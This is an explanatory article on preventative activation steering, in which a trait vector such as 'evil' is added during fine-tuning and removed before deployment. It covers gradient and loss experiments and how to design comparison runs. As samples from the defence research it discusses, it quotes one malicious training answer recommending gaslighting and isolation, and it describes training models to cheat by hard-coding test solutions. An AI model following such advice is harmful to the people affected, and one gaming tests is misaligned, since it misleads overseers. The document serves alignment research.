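# Activation steering used in training and removed at deployment: what the weights learn, and how to test it

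## Steering in training, steering at evaluation, and the difference between them

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a fixed vector, a list of numbers, to the internal values the model computes as it processes text. Most people steer a model while it generates answers. Newer work instead adds the vector during training and removes it before deployment.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, on 4,681 examples of malicious advice. In one example, a user asks for psychological techniques to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting the person and isolating them from anyone who might disagree. Throughout training, the researchers added an "evil" vector to the model's activations, pushing it toward cruel answers. They then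 removed the vector and put questions to the model. The procedure is a defence, meant to leave the model less malicious than the same examples would have made it without the vector.

### Where the vector goes in

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers. That vector passes through a series of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. Both parts read from a shared channel, called the residual stream, and add their output back to it, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on how transformers work. The residual stream holds the running total of what the layers have added, and the model predicts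 the next token from the final total.

This additive design makes steering easy. If a researcher adds a vector after layer 20, it enters the stream in the same form as a layer's output, and every later layer receives it as part of its input.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new examples. The model assigns a probability to each token of the example text, and the loss rises as those probabilities fall. An algorithm called an optimizer then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The weights carry over from one text to the next, but the model computes new activations for each text.

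Updating every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so Grant and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) explains that LoRA assumes the change a model needs is simple enough to factor into two thin matrices. A frozen weight matrix W becomes W + BA, and training updates only B and A. The rank, the dimension the two matrices share, was 64 here, so each adapter reduces its input to 64 numbers before computing a correction. The evil vector was also frozen, so whatever the model learned from the malicious examples is in the adapters.

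Ostermann and colleagues classify ways of adapting a model by what they change: fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations while the model runs, so switching it off undoes it. Steering during training fits this scheme awkwardly, because the steering itself can be fully undone but the weight changes learned under it remain.

### Computing a trait vector

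The evil vector comes from a method called "persona vectors", which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three co-authors published in July 2025. As Grant and colleagues describe it, the original model answers each of a set of questions twice, under different system prompts. The first prompt begins "You are an evil assistant" and continues with one of five instructions describing the trait. The second is only "You are a helpful assistant." A separate language model scores both answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep the pair if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.

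For each answer they keep, they record the residual stream at every layer and average it over the tokens of the response, leaving out the prompt. The trait vector at a given layer is then a subtraction:

v = (mean activation on trait text) − (mean activation on non-trait text)

Features that the two sets of answers share, such as their subject and ordinary grammar, largely cancel. The vector retains the differences, which include the trait and anything that happens to vary with it, such as tone or length, so it isolates the trait better when the two sets differ in little else.

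Steering then follows one rule. If h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, the model continues its computation with

h' = h + c·v

where c is the coefficient, a number the researcher picks. Some papers write it as epsilon or alpha. Grant and colleagues add the vector at the output of the twentieth layer, at every token position, with c = 2 in their main runs.

The vector v keeps its original length, so setting the coefficient c to 1 moves an activation by the full distance between the average activations for non-trait and trait answers, and setting it to 2 moves it twice as far. If activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (3, 1) on trait answers and (1, 1) on non-trait answers, v would be (2, 0), and a coefficient of 2 would add (4, 0) to the activation at every token.

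Steering coefficients do not carry over from one set-up to another. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, steer a single layer and vary the coefficient from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, steer all the layers together, so the effects accumulate and a coefficient of 1 gives a different total amount of steering than it would at a single layer. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, use a coefficient of 5, with vectors they extract from prompts they chose themselves.

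### Four combinations

A researcher can switch the vector on or off during training and, independently, during testing, which gives four combinations.

| | Vector off at evaluation | Vector on at evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Vector off in training** | Undefended model | Inference-time steering |
| **Vector on in training** | Preventative steering | Steering kept on |

The undefended model is fine-tuned on the same data with no protection. In preventative steering, the opening case, the trait vector is added during fine-tuning and removed afterwards. Models are evaluated without steering in the left-hand column and with steering in the right-hand column, regardless of how they were trained.

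Inference-time steering can push the model in opposite directions, depending on the sign of c. Someone who wants to suppress a trait in a finished model subtracts the trait vector (negative c), while someone who wants a control for the bottom right cell adds it, exactly as in training.

The experiments also differ in which model receives the vector. Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi steer the model after fine-tuning it, so their runs belong in the top right cell of the table. Tang and colleagues subtract the vector from the original model, before any fine-tuning. They do this because the vector came from that model's activations, and because it separates the vector's effect from whatever fine-tuning changed. The design is sensible, but it fits neither row of the table because the model has not been trained on the trait data.

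Few papers cover all four combinations of training with or without steering and evaluating with or without it. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, covers all four, using a fixed steering at inference. It also tests the untrained model with and without that steering.

The method in the bottom row also has uses other than suppression. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, use it to try to make models better at tasks such as mathematics. Their vector is the mean activation on reference solutions minus the mean activation on the model's own attempts. They add it in the middle layer, on answer tokens only, while the model trains on the reference solutions. At test time they inject nothing, so "any gain must be stored in the parameters." They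 also test the same trained model with the vector left on.

That last comparison isolates a quantity with no settled name in the literature; "train–eval gap" is a plain description of it. Write S(θ, c) for the average trait score of a model with weights θ when the vector is running at coefficient c. For weights trained at coefficient c, the train–eval gap is

S(θ, c) − S(θ, 0)

with the same θ in both terms. Nothing differs between the two measurements except the vector. Suppose, with invented figures, that a preventatively steered model scores 10 with the vector off and 70 with it on, and that the undefended model scores 90. The gap is 60. The 80 points between the undefended model and the preventatively steered one are something else, because those are two different sets of weights, and the two differences support different conclusions.

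There is no reason to expect the gap to be zero. During training, the loss is computed with the vector in place, so the optimizer adjusts the weights to do well on h + c·v. The deployed model runs on h alone, and the training loss was never computed for that case.

### Why anyone would add the trait

It is often impractical to stop a model from learning malice by deleting the malicious examples. Someone may have poisoned the data, or the unwanted trait may come bundled with material the developer needs. Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi describe an innocent-looking case in which they teach a model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. A true new fact resembles a fabrication to a model that has not been trained on it, because either way the model has to state something it had no grounds for. Training on new facts may therefore teach the facts, and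 may also teach a general readiness to state things the model is unsure of. A developer who wants only the facts cannot remove that readiness by filtering the data.

Preventative steering is a proposal for separating an unwanted trait from the rest of what a model learns in fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues summarise the idea this way: adding the trait's vector during fine-tuning means that the optimizer does not have to encode the trait in the weights. An ordinary model gives malicious answers a low probability, so the loss on them is high, and one way to lower it is to change the weights until the activations sit further along the evil direction. If the vector has already moved the activations there, that part of the loss should be gone before training starts. The weight updates should then do less to produce the shift and can fit whatever else the examples contain. When the developer removes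 the vector, the shift it caused is removed too.

This is a hypothesis about what the weights learn, and a model could show less of a trait after such training even if the hypothesis is wrong. Preventative steering would still have a practical advantage, because it leaves ordinary weights that anyone can serve as usual, whereas inference-time steering has to run on every token for as long as the model is in service.

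Inoculation prompting does the same thing with prompts instead of steering. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) define it as changing the training prompts to explicitly request the undesired behaviour, then testing the model without that request. One of their datasets teaches a model to write code but also to cheat by writing programs that only satisfy the test cases. To inoculate against the cheating, they add an instruction to the training prompts, such as to hard-code the solution to pass the tests, and leave the solutions in the data unchanged.

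Their explanation matches the one for vectors. If the prompt already gets the model to cheat, training puts less pressure on the model to internalise cheating. Wichers and colleagues say that preventative steering can count as a variant of inoculation prompting that changes the activations instead of the text. Riché and colleagues apply the same idea using adapter weights. They train a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it and leave it attached while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first adapter.

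Inoculation prompts and steering vectors are related, but they enter the model differently, so findings about prompts may not apply to vectors. For each example, Grant and colleagues draw an inoculation prompt at random from a bank of three and place it at the start of the first user message. The prompt's effect on later tokens depends on how the model interprets it, whereas steering adds the same vector at every token, regardless of the text.

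### How the trait is scored

All of these comparisons need a score for how evil or sycophantic a model is. Grant and colleagues ask the model 20 open-ended questions, chosen to give the trait a chance to appear, and sample 10 responses to each at temperature 1, so the answers vary. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rates each of the 200 question-and-answer pairs from 0 to 100 using a written rubric for the trait. Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi use the same judge and the same numbers of questions and samples to score hallucination.

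To get a finer rating than a single number generated by the judge, Grant and colleagues take the judge's 20 most likely answer tokens, keep the integers, and average them weighted by their probabilities. If the judge splits its probability evenly between 60 and 80, the rating is 70. A model's trait score is the mean rating over all 200 responses, so very different sets of responses can produce the same score. For example, 200 mildly callous answers rated 30 give the same score as 60 vicious ones rated 100 and 140 harmless ones rated 0.

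The error bars may also be unreliable. Grant and colleagues compute the standard error as if all 200 responses were independent, but 10 answers to the same question tend to be similar. Riché and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own evaluation, where 480 responses come from 48 questions. Intervals computed this way are a poor guide to how the model would do on different questions.

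The judge uses a second rubric to rate coherence, meaning whether the response is well formed and fits the question, regardless of its morals. Without this rating, a broken model would look like one that was no longer evil. For example, Grant and colleagues show an output made of stray programming identifiers, from a model they had trained at a coefficient of 100. The judge correctly gave it 0 for evil, but also 0 for coherence, so the evil score is not evidence that the model had improved.

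Because the results all depend on the judge model, Grant and colleagues checked it against others. They had Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, rescore 192,000 responses, and looked at 5,005 pairs of conditions that the original judge had rated significantly differently. Llama-3.3-70B significantly reversed none of those differences. Absolute scores varied more between judges. In a separate comparison of four judge models, GPT-4.1-mini was the most lenient, scoring about 10 points below the median, so trait scores from papers that used different judges can't be compared directly. The judges agreed even less on coherence. On the evil runs, GPT-4.1-mini scored 3.8% of responses below 50, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 9.1% below 50.

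## What the weights learn while a vector is supplied

Suppose a model's malice depends on a single number, the position of its activations along the evil vector. Real models are more complicated, so the equations here are only an illustration. But definite predictions about preventative steering follow from them, and several can be checked against measurements by Grant and colleagues.

### A model with one number

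The original model starts at position a₀. It would fit the fine-tuning data best at some other position, a∗. Steering adds a fixed amount s, and training changes the weights so that they add an amount d. Take the loss to be the squared distance from the best position:

L = (a₀ + d + s − a∗)²

The optimizer can change only d, and the loss is lowest when

d = a∗ − a₀ − s

With the vector on, the activations then sit at a₀ + d + s, which equals a∗. With the vector off, they sit at a₀ + d, which equals a∗ − s. Here are the results for a model that starts at 0 and data that call for 10:

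| Steering during training (s) | Shift the weights learn (d) | Position with vector on | Position with vector off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 16 | −6 | 10 | −6 |
| −6 | 16 | 10 | 16 |

Suppose the training data calls for a shift of 10 toward a trait. Without steering, the weights learn the whole shift. If a vector supplies 6, the weights learn the remaining 4, which stays after the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 10, the weights learn none of the shift. If it supplies 16, the weights learn a shift of 6 away from the trait, so the deployed model ends up further from the trait than the original model was.

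A negative s means steering away from the trait during training. The weights have to compensate, so they learn more of the trait than the data alone would have taught them. This would strengthen an unwanted trait, but it could also help teach a desired one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) suggest steering against a desired behaviour while training on examples of it. Chen, Vyas and colleagues instead add a vector pointing toward better solutions. By the same reasoning, the weights should learn less of that shift, so if the method improves them, it must do so in some other way.

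In every row, switching the vector on moves the activations by exactly s. This would be true of any weights, including the original model's, so this gap in activations is not evidence that training had any effect. Training determines where the activations sit with the vector off and on. When s is 6, the preventatively steered model sits at 4 with the vector off and 10 with it on, while the undefended model would sit at 10 and 16. Trait scores need not rise in proportion to the activations, so the gap in scores can differ between two models even when the vector is the same.

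The weights end up in the same place whatever the starting point a₀, which only affects how far they have to move. If a model has already learned the trait in full, so that a₀ is 10, and it trains on the same data with a vector worth 6, the weights learn −6 and the unsteered model ends at 4, as before. Compensation should therefore make an already evil model less evil, even though it trains only on malicious examples. A defence that only stopped the model from learning would leave it as evil as it was.

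### Treating a weight change as a shift

The one-number model treats d as something the weights add to the activations, just as steering adds s. For a single linear layer with weights W and input x, this is exact, because

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + (ΔW)x

and the last term is a shift in the layer's output. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out how far the idea carries over to an MLP, which is not linear. The usual MLP in current models computes

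GLU(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where W_g, W_u and W_d are weight matrices, φ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. They make a small change Δh to the input, separately make small changes to the three matrices, and keep only the terms proportional to those changes (hence "first-order"). The two results have the same form. Where steering gives W_g Δh and W_u Δh, fine-tuning gives (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h. Fine-tuning also produces one extra term, from the change to W_d. A vector added before the MLP cannot reproduce that term, but one added after it can.

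This equivalence holds for small changes, but a full fine-tuning run may make larger ones. Adila and colleagues also show that weight changes and steering can express different functions. A transformer layer outputs its input x plus a computed correction F(x). Retraining the last matrix of the MLP changes F(x) and leaves x alone, while steering after the layer acts on the sum and cannot treat the two parts separately. The steering they analyze can also depend on the input, which makes it more flexible than a fixed vector.

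The shift (ΔW)x depends on x, so it varies from token to token, while a steering vector is the same everywhere. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) contrasts deleting a direction from the activations with adding a constant vector. Deletion is a linear operation, so an engineer can build it into the weights exactly, but the weights cannot absorb an added constant because that operation is not linear. The same obstacle should apply when a weight change has to cancel a steering vector. A LoRA adapter multiplies its input by BA, so it can produce a nearly constant shift only if its inputs have a lot in common.

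Fine-tuning often comes close to adding a constant vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that apply what they learned in fine-tuning far outside the fine-tuning data. They found that in many published cases the LoRA adapter essentially adds a constant steering vector that pushes the model toward a general concept. When they trained steering vectors from scratch on the same tasks, with no adapter, the models generalised in the same surprising way.

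Some of what fine-tuning teaches seems to need a correction that depends on the input, which a constant vector can't provide. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning matched full fine-tuning on mathematics for nearly all the models and datasets, and where they fell short, LoRA usually closed the gap. A trait like malice, which can affect almost any answer, seems a good candidate for a roughly constant shift.

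### The training signal changes direction

At the start of training, d is 0, and gradient descent pushes it in proportion to a∗ − a₀ − s. Without steering, the push is toward the trait. Steering weakens this push and reverses it once s is larger than a∗ − a₀.

Grant and colleagues measured this push in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. They ran the malicious examples through the model and computed, for each token, the direction in which a small change to the layer 20 activation would lower the loss fastest. They then averaged the cosine between that direction and the evil vector over all tokens outside the prompt. They call the gradient amplifying if the average is positive, meaning it pushes the activations further toward evil, and attenuating if the average is negative.

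Over 200 examples, the training signal along the evil vector averaged +0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with the vector added at c = 2, so steering reversed the signal's direction.

Without steering, the gradient along a random vector of the same length was close to zero, and adding the vector made it attenuating. The one-number model accounts for this too. Fitting the data requires no movement in a random direction, so a∗ equals a₀, and the weights can only learn to cancel the vector there. Inoculation prompts behaved differently from either vector. They lowered the cosine along the evil vector to 0.0023, compared with 0.0145 under neutral prompts. This removed most of the push toward evil without reversing it.

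These cosines are tiny. At a cosine of 0.02, only about 0.04% of the gradient's squared length lies along the vector. The size of that component alone is no reason to think it matters, though it can add up if it keeps the same sign over several hundred weight updates.

The gradient also changed during training. Grant and colleagues saved copies of the weights along the way and measured each copy with the vector on and off, using 100 of the examples:

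| Weights and vector | Cosine at start | Cosine at end |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended run, vector off | 0.0122 | −0.0041 |
| Preventative steering, vector on | −0.0226 | −0.0040 |
| Preventative steering, vector off | 0.0122 | 0.0308 |

This is close to what compensation predicts. In the undefended run, the push toward evil disappears as the model acquires the trait. In the steered run, the push away from evil fades as the weights learn to offset the vector. Switching the vector off with those same weights leaves the activations further from the position that fits the data than they were at the start, and the push toward evil is larger than it was then.

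The last row also suggests a risk. If someone later fine-tunes the deployed model on similar data without the vector, the initial gradient will point more strongly toward the trait than the original model's did. We can't tell from the cosines how fast the trait would return, because they measure the gradient's direction and not its size.

Other results from Grant and colleagues bear on the odd prediction about the starting point. They fine-tuned a model on the malicious examples with no defence until it scored 91.7 for evil, then continued training on the same examples. Without steering, the final score was 91.4. Compared with that, steering lowered the final score by 61.0 points at c = 2 and by 88.4 points at c = 9. At each coefficient they tested on both models, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the reduction on the original model, which started without the trait. Inoculation prompts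 lowered the evil model's score by at most 1.6 points.

Other traits fit the one-number model less well. After training with steering at c = 2, the original model scored 0.0 for talking like a pirate, but a model that already talked like a pirate scored 12.9. For writing in capitals, the corresponding scores were 0.0 and 25.1. Three passes through the data may have been too few to undo these habits, or the starting point may matter more than the one-number model predicts.

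### Forcing the gradient's sign

Steering reverses the gradient and also reduces the trait, but one need not cause the other. To find out, Grant and colleagues changed the gradient directly. During training, at every layer and every token, they took the part of the gradient along the evil vector and forced it to be attenuating or amplifying, keeping its size. These are the resulting evil scores after one pass through the data:

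| Training set-up | Gradient left alone | Forced attenuating | Forced amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious examples, no steering | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 |
| Malicious examples, steering at c = 2 | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 |
| Ordinary examples, no steering | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Without steering, an attenuating gradient kept the model from becoming evil on malicious data. An amplifying gradient overrode the protection that steering gave, and it made a model evil even when the training examples were harmless. The same manipulations along a random direction left the undefended model's score between 91 and 92. So the sign of the gradient along the evil vector affects whether a model acquires the trait.

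However, forcing the gradient also made the models less coherent. On the malicious data, the undefended model's coherence was 89.4. Forcing the gradient to be attenuating lowered it to a tolerable 81.8, but forcing it to be amplifying lowered it to 31.0. The model that became evil on ordinary data had a coherence of 47.5, so its score of 97.7 comes from a badly damaged model. The manipulation is also much heavier than preventative steering, because it acts at all 28 layers, while preventative steering adds the vector at one.

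When the researchers forced an attenuating gradient for three passes through the data, the model's output collapsed into word fragments, with a coherence of 0. The one-number model suggests that this happened because forcing the sign removes a stopping point. In ordinary training, the push on d shrinks to zero as the activations approach a∗, but when the sign is forced, the activations keep moving in the same direction until training ends. Ordinary steering at c = 2 settles after a small displacement, but at c = 100 it produces the same collapse, presumably because the weights would have to move too far to compensate.

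### The loss as the coefficient rises

A simple calculation links the gradient to the loss. Raising c by a small amount moves every activation by the same small multiple of v, and the effects on the loss add up over the tokens:

dL/dc = Σₜ (∇L at token t) · v

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, and its product with v is its projection on the vector. When the sum is negative, adding more of the vector lowers the loss, and training would push the activations in the same direction. When the sum is positive, adding more of the vector raises the loss, and training pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The loss is therefore at a minimum where the sum changes from negative to positive as more of the vector is added.

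Grant and colleagues confirmed this on 44 loss curves, covering two vectors, two datasets and several prompts. The sum changed sign within 0.06 of the coefficient with the lowest loss. Since the relation is a piece of calculus, the agreement is a check on their measurements and does not support any particular theory of steering. (The average cosine is only an approximation to the sum, because it gives every token equal weight. Its sign change was up to 0.41 away from the minimum.)

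The loss was lowest at c = 0.75 for the evil vector and the malicious examples, a value that calculus alone can't predict. The shift that best fits these examples is therefore roughly three-quarters of the distance between the model's average ordinary and evil answers. This shift is a∗ − a₀ in the one-number model. The main experiments use c = 2, which is well over twice as much, so the weights should learn to offset the excess.

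With the inoculation prompts also present, the minimum moved to c = 0.25, perhaps because the prompts had already moved the model most of the way toward evil, leaving less for the vector to add.

### Explaining away and pushing back

The usual account of preventative steering, that the vector spares the weights from having to learn the trait, goes by the name "explaining away". Bhalla and colleagues give a mathematical version of it for training that rewards some answers over others and penalises the model for straying too far from where it started. The best final model has a known form:

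π∗(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β sets the penalty's strength. If the reward favours an unwanted trait, the exponential contains a factor for that trait. Steering the starting model toward the trait builds the same factor into π₀, so training no longer needs to add it. They describe inoculation prompting, filtering the data and correcting the reward as other ways to cancel the factor.

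In one test of steering during training, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on data with traits such as overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness planted in 5% of the prompts. Steering substantially reduced the traits, though by different amounts. This shows that the method can work in this kind of training, but other explanations could also account for the reduction.

Explaining away makes a prediction that is easier to check: the loss on the malicious examples should fall while the vector is on. Grant and colleagues measured the loss on the malicious examples before training, with different things added to the original model:

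| Added to the model | Average loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 |
| Evil vector at c = 2 | 3.968 |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.938 |
| Inoculation prompts | 3.358 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.831 |

The inoculation prompts lowered the loss by 0.345 nats (units of surprise based on natural logarithms), which makes a typical token about 41% more probable. The evil vector raised the loss by 0.265 nats, which makes a typical token about 23% less probable. A random vector raised the loss by about the same amount.

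The evil vector lowered the loss at coefficients up to 1, so explaining away may be part of what happens there. At higher coefficients the loss got worse, but the defence kept getting stronger. The evil score after training fell from 63.3 at c = 1 to 33.3 at c = 2 and 2.8 at c = 9. The protection at the higher coefficients therefore cannot come from the examples becoming easier to predict.

The one-number model allows both effects. When s is smaller than a∗ − a₀, the vector supplies part of the required shift and the weights learn the rest. When s is larger, the vector overshoots and the weights learn to shift in the opposite direction. A higher loss is not enough to give protection, since a random vector raises the loss almost as much and generally offers little protection. The direction of the errors also matters. Grant and colleagues suggest a similar reading, in which the loss measures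 the size of the model's errors and the gradient cosine measures their direction along the vector.

This difference may also explain why inoculation prompts have so little effect on a model that is already evil. Such a model already assigns malicious examples a high probability, so a prompt can't raise it much. A vector pushes the activations too far regardless of that probability, so the weights have to change in response.

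### What one number leaves out

The one-number model predicts that the weights learn nothing about the trait at the minimum of the loss, and that past the minimum the trained model is less evil than the original, which scores 0.0. Yet the model trained at c = 1 scored 63.3, far above either prediction. An uneven rise in the trait score with the activations would not explain this result, because any score that rises with a would still put the trained model no higher than the original.

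Averaging may be part of the problem. The minimum at 0.75 is the best single coefficient for all tokens together, but individual tokens may need very different amounts. As an invented example, suppose half the tokens need a position of 20, the other half need 0, and the model starts at 0. The best constant vector is then 10. If the model can distinguish the two kinds of token, its weights will learn to add 10 on the first kind and subtract 10 on the second. The average shift from the weights is zero, but without the vector the model still moves halfway to the trait on the tokens that carry it. Grant and colleagues leave the loss on trait-carrying tokens to future work, so nobody has checked how much this explains.

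The trait may also involve more than one direction. In another version of the experiment, the researchers deleted the part of the gradient along the evil vector at every layer, instead of forcing its sign. Without steering, this would leave the one-number model with no signal to learn from, but the actual model scored 89.6, almost the same as the 90.0 it scored with the gradient unchanged. Evidently, training on the malicious examples can make a model evil even without the part of the gradient along this vector.

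Deleting the same part of the gradient during preventative steering raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2. The defence was weaker, so the reversed gradient does contribute. But the vector must also protect the model in some other way, because the score should have returned to about 90 if the reversed gradient were the whole defence.

It is not clear what that other way is. Adding the vector changes the gradient mostly in one direction, which accounts for 65.2% of the change by squared length. But that direction has a cosine of only 0.254 with the evil vector. Grant and colleagues calculate that no more than about 8% of the total change lies along the evil vector, so an account that follows only that vector misses most of what steering does to the gradient.

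There is also a step between the gradient and the activations that the one-number model skips. Gradient descent changes weights, and the activations move only as a consequence. To first order, the activation at token t moves by

Δhₜ ≈ −η Σᵤ Jₜ Jᵤᵀ (∇L at token u)

where η is the learning rate, u runs over all the tokens, and the matrix J for a token describes how its activation responds to each weight. The movement at one token therefore depends on the gradients at all the others, and the matrices can turn a push in one direction into movement in another. Deleting the gradient along the evil vector does not guarantee that the activations will stay where they are along it. This may be one reason why the score of 89.6 was so high.

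The gradient is still useful for predicting how training moves the activations. Grant and colleagues took one training step on each of 100 examples, with and without the vector, then turned the vector off and measured how the activations had moved. Steering shifted the movement away from evil for 88% of the examples at layer 16, and for all of them at layers 20 and 24. However, this test used a single step of plain gradient descent on all the weights, while the main experiments train LoRA adapters with a more complicated optimizer over hundreds of steps.

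The gradient cosine requires only a few hundred examples and no training, so it could help a developer choose a vector. In one test, it correctly predicted that vectors for different traits would not be interchangeable. On sycophantic data, supplying the evil vector made the gradient attenuating along the sycophancy vector, and training with the evil vector at c = 5 lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. On malicious data, the gradient stayed amplifying along the evil vector when the sycophancy vector was supplied, and training with the sycophancy vector at c = 5 lowered the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4.

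Hallucination is the clearest case where the cosine is misleading. Training on hallucinated answers gives an amplifying gradient of 0.0090 along the hallucination vector. Steering at c = 9 lowers it by 0.0526, a larger shift than the evil vector produces at c = 2, yet the hallucination score falls only from 99.3 to 86.0. The vector might capture only part of hallucination, such as a confident tone, and leave the weights free to learn the rest in other directions. The cosine can also mislead in the opposite way. Steering at c = 2 completely stops the model from learning to answer in Spanish, although the gradient along the Spanish vector is still slightly amplifying.

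## Choosing the runs to compare

The gradient cosine takes little compute, but for hallucination it suggested much stronger protection than the vector gave. To find out whether a vector protects a model, a researcher has to train several models and compare them. The researcher first extracts the vector and checks that it causes the trait in the starting model, then chooses where to add it, tries a range of coefficients, and trains the arms (the models to compare). Finally, the researcher evaluates each arm with the vector off, on and subtracted.

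### Checking the vector

Extraction failures can be easy to miss. Grant and colleagues instructed Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, another small chat model, to be evil, and collected 1,000 answers. Nearly all were refusals, and the judge rated none evil, so no pairs passed the usual filter. The direction they extracted from these answers separated refusals from normal answers. Adding it to the starting model produced incoherent rather than evil text, and preventative steering with it gave no protection.

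They got a working vector by using text from a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had given evil answers to the same questions. They ran 759 pairs of its answers through Qwen3-4B and computed the vector from Qwen3-4B's activations. At c = 2, this vector raised the starting model's evil score from 0 to 42.8, but coherence fell from 96.2 to 64.2.

The check is to add the vector to the starting model, without changing its weights, and see whether the trait appears before the text becomes incoherent. A vector that fails this check may still protect a model. On Qwen3-4B, a pirate vector at c = 3 produced almost no pirate speech (a score of 0.1), yet training with it lowered the pirate score from 95.2 to 2.5. In such a case, we lack evidence that the vector carries the trait, so "the vector supplied the trait during training" is no longer a good explanation of the protection.

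The contrasting prompt also affects the vector. The prompt is neutral for evil, but for pirate speech Grant and colleagues added an instruction to speak plain, standard English. The evil vector therefore runs from ordinary answers to evil ones, while the pirate vector runs from deliberately plain speech to pirate speech, so a coefficient of 2 does not mean the same thing for both.

### Where to add it

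Grant and colleagues steer layer 20 of 28 in their main model and keep the same relative depth in others, which gives layer 26 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and layer 23 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Tang and colleagues choose a layer for each trait, using layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the 14B model, they scale these layers by depth and acknowledge that a search might have found better ones. Some code counts the embedding as a layer and some doesn't, so it is easy to extract a vector at one layer and add it at the next by mistake.

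It is easy to underestimate the total dose when steering every layer, because the vector at a late layer already includes much of what earlier layers contributed. Suppose the trait separates the two sets of answers by 1 unit after the first layer, 2 after the second and 3 after the third. If each layer passes on what it receives, adding all three vectors gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units, twice the natural difference of 3. Grant and colleagues warn of this compounding in the one experiment where they steer all 28 layers. All-layer steering may still be the better defence for some traits, but a fair comparison with single-layer steering has to match their results rather than their coefficients.

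Token positions matter both for extracting the vector and for adding it. To extract it, researchers can average activations over the whole response. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) instead reads activations at fixed positions between the user's text and the response, where the chat format inserts marker tokens. The number of these tokens differs between models, so the best position can differ too. Researchers should steer the same positions at evaluation as in training. If they add the vector to every token in training but only to the generated tokens in testing, the "vector on" result comes from a condition the model wasn't trained under.

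### Sweeping the coefficient

A quick sweep of coefficients on the starting model shows where the vector produces the trait and where it makes the text incoherent, but not which coefficients will work in training, because the weights can adapt during training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the evil vector at c = 9 raised the loss on the malicious examples by 7.3 nats before training, which makes a typical token over 1,400 times less probable. Yet after Grant and colleagues trained the model with this vector and then removed it, the model had a coherence of 78.6 and an evil score of 23.1, compared with an evil score of 90.9 for the undefended model.

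The training sweep therefore needs its own runs, one for each coefficient. Grant and colleagues used eight coefficients from 0.5 to 9. Testing only one can be misleading, even for a measurement that needs no training. For the Spanish vector, the gradient cosine was −0.0923 at c = 1.5, 0.0015 at c = 2 and −0.0534 at c = 3. Someone who looked only at c = 2 would conclude that the vector hardly affects the gradient.

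### The arms

| Arm | Training | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | Trait and coherence before any training |
| Undefended model | Trait data, no vector | How much of the trait the data teach |
| Trait vector | Trait data, vector added | The defence under test |
| Random vector | Trait data, random vector of equal length | What any disturbance of this size does |
| Another trait's vector | Trait data, other vector rescaled to equal length | Whether protection depends on the particular trait |
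| Negative coefficient | Trait data, trait vector subtracted | Whether the weights compensate by learning more of the trait |

The trained arms should differ only in the vector, with the same starting weights, examples, learning rate, system prompt and number of steps. The number of steps is easy to overlook. In one of Grant and colleagues' tests of inoculation prompting, a harmless habit in the training data was at 9% of its undefended level after one pass and 51% after three. So the same defence could look crude or fairly selective depending on when training stopped.

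Even if the starting model already has the trait, the comparison needs an undefended arm, because further training can change the score without any defence. Grant and colleagues began one experiment with a moderately evil model, which scored 34.3. After more training on the same data with a single inoculation prompt, the score averaged 25.5 over six prompts, a drop of 8.8 points. More training with no defence lowered the score to 30.3, so the prompts account for only 4.8 points of that drop.

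The random control vector has to match the trait vector in length, since a longer vector disturbs the model more. Repeating the control run with several random vectors would show how much the result depends on the direction drawn.

In the negative-coefficient arm, the trait score needs room to rise. The undefended model already scores 91.7 after training on Grant and colleagues' most malicious data, so a further increase would be hard to see. Their milder data would make a better test, because the undefended model scores only 34.3 after training on it.

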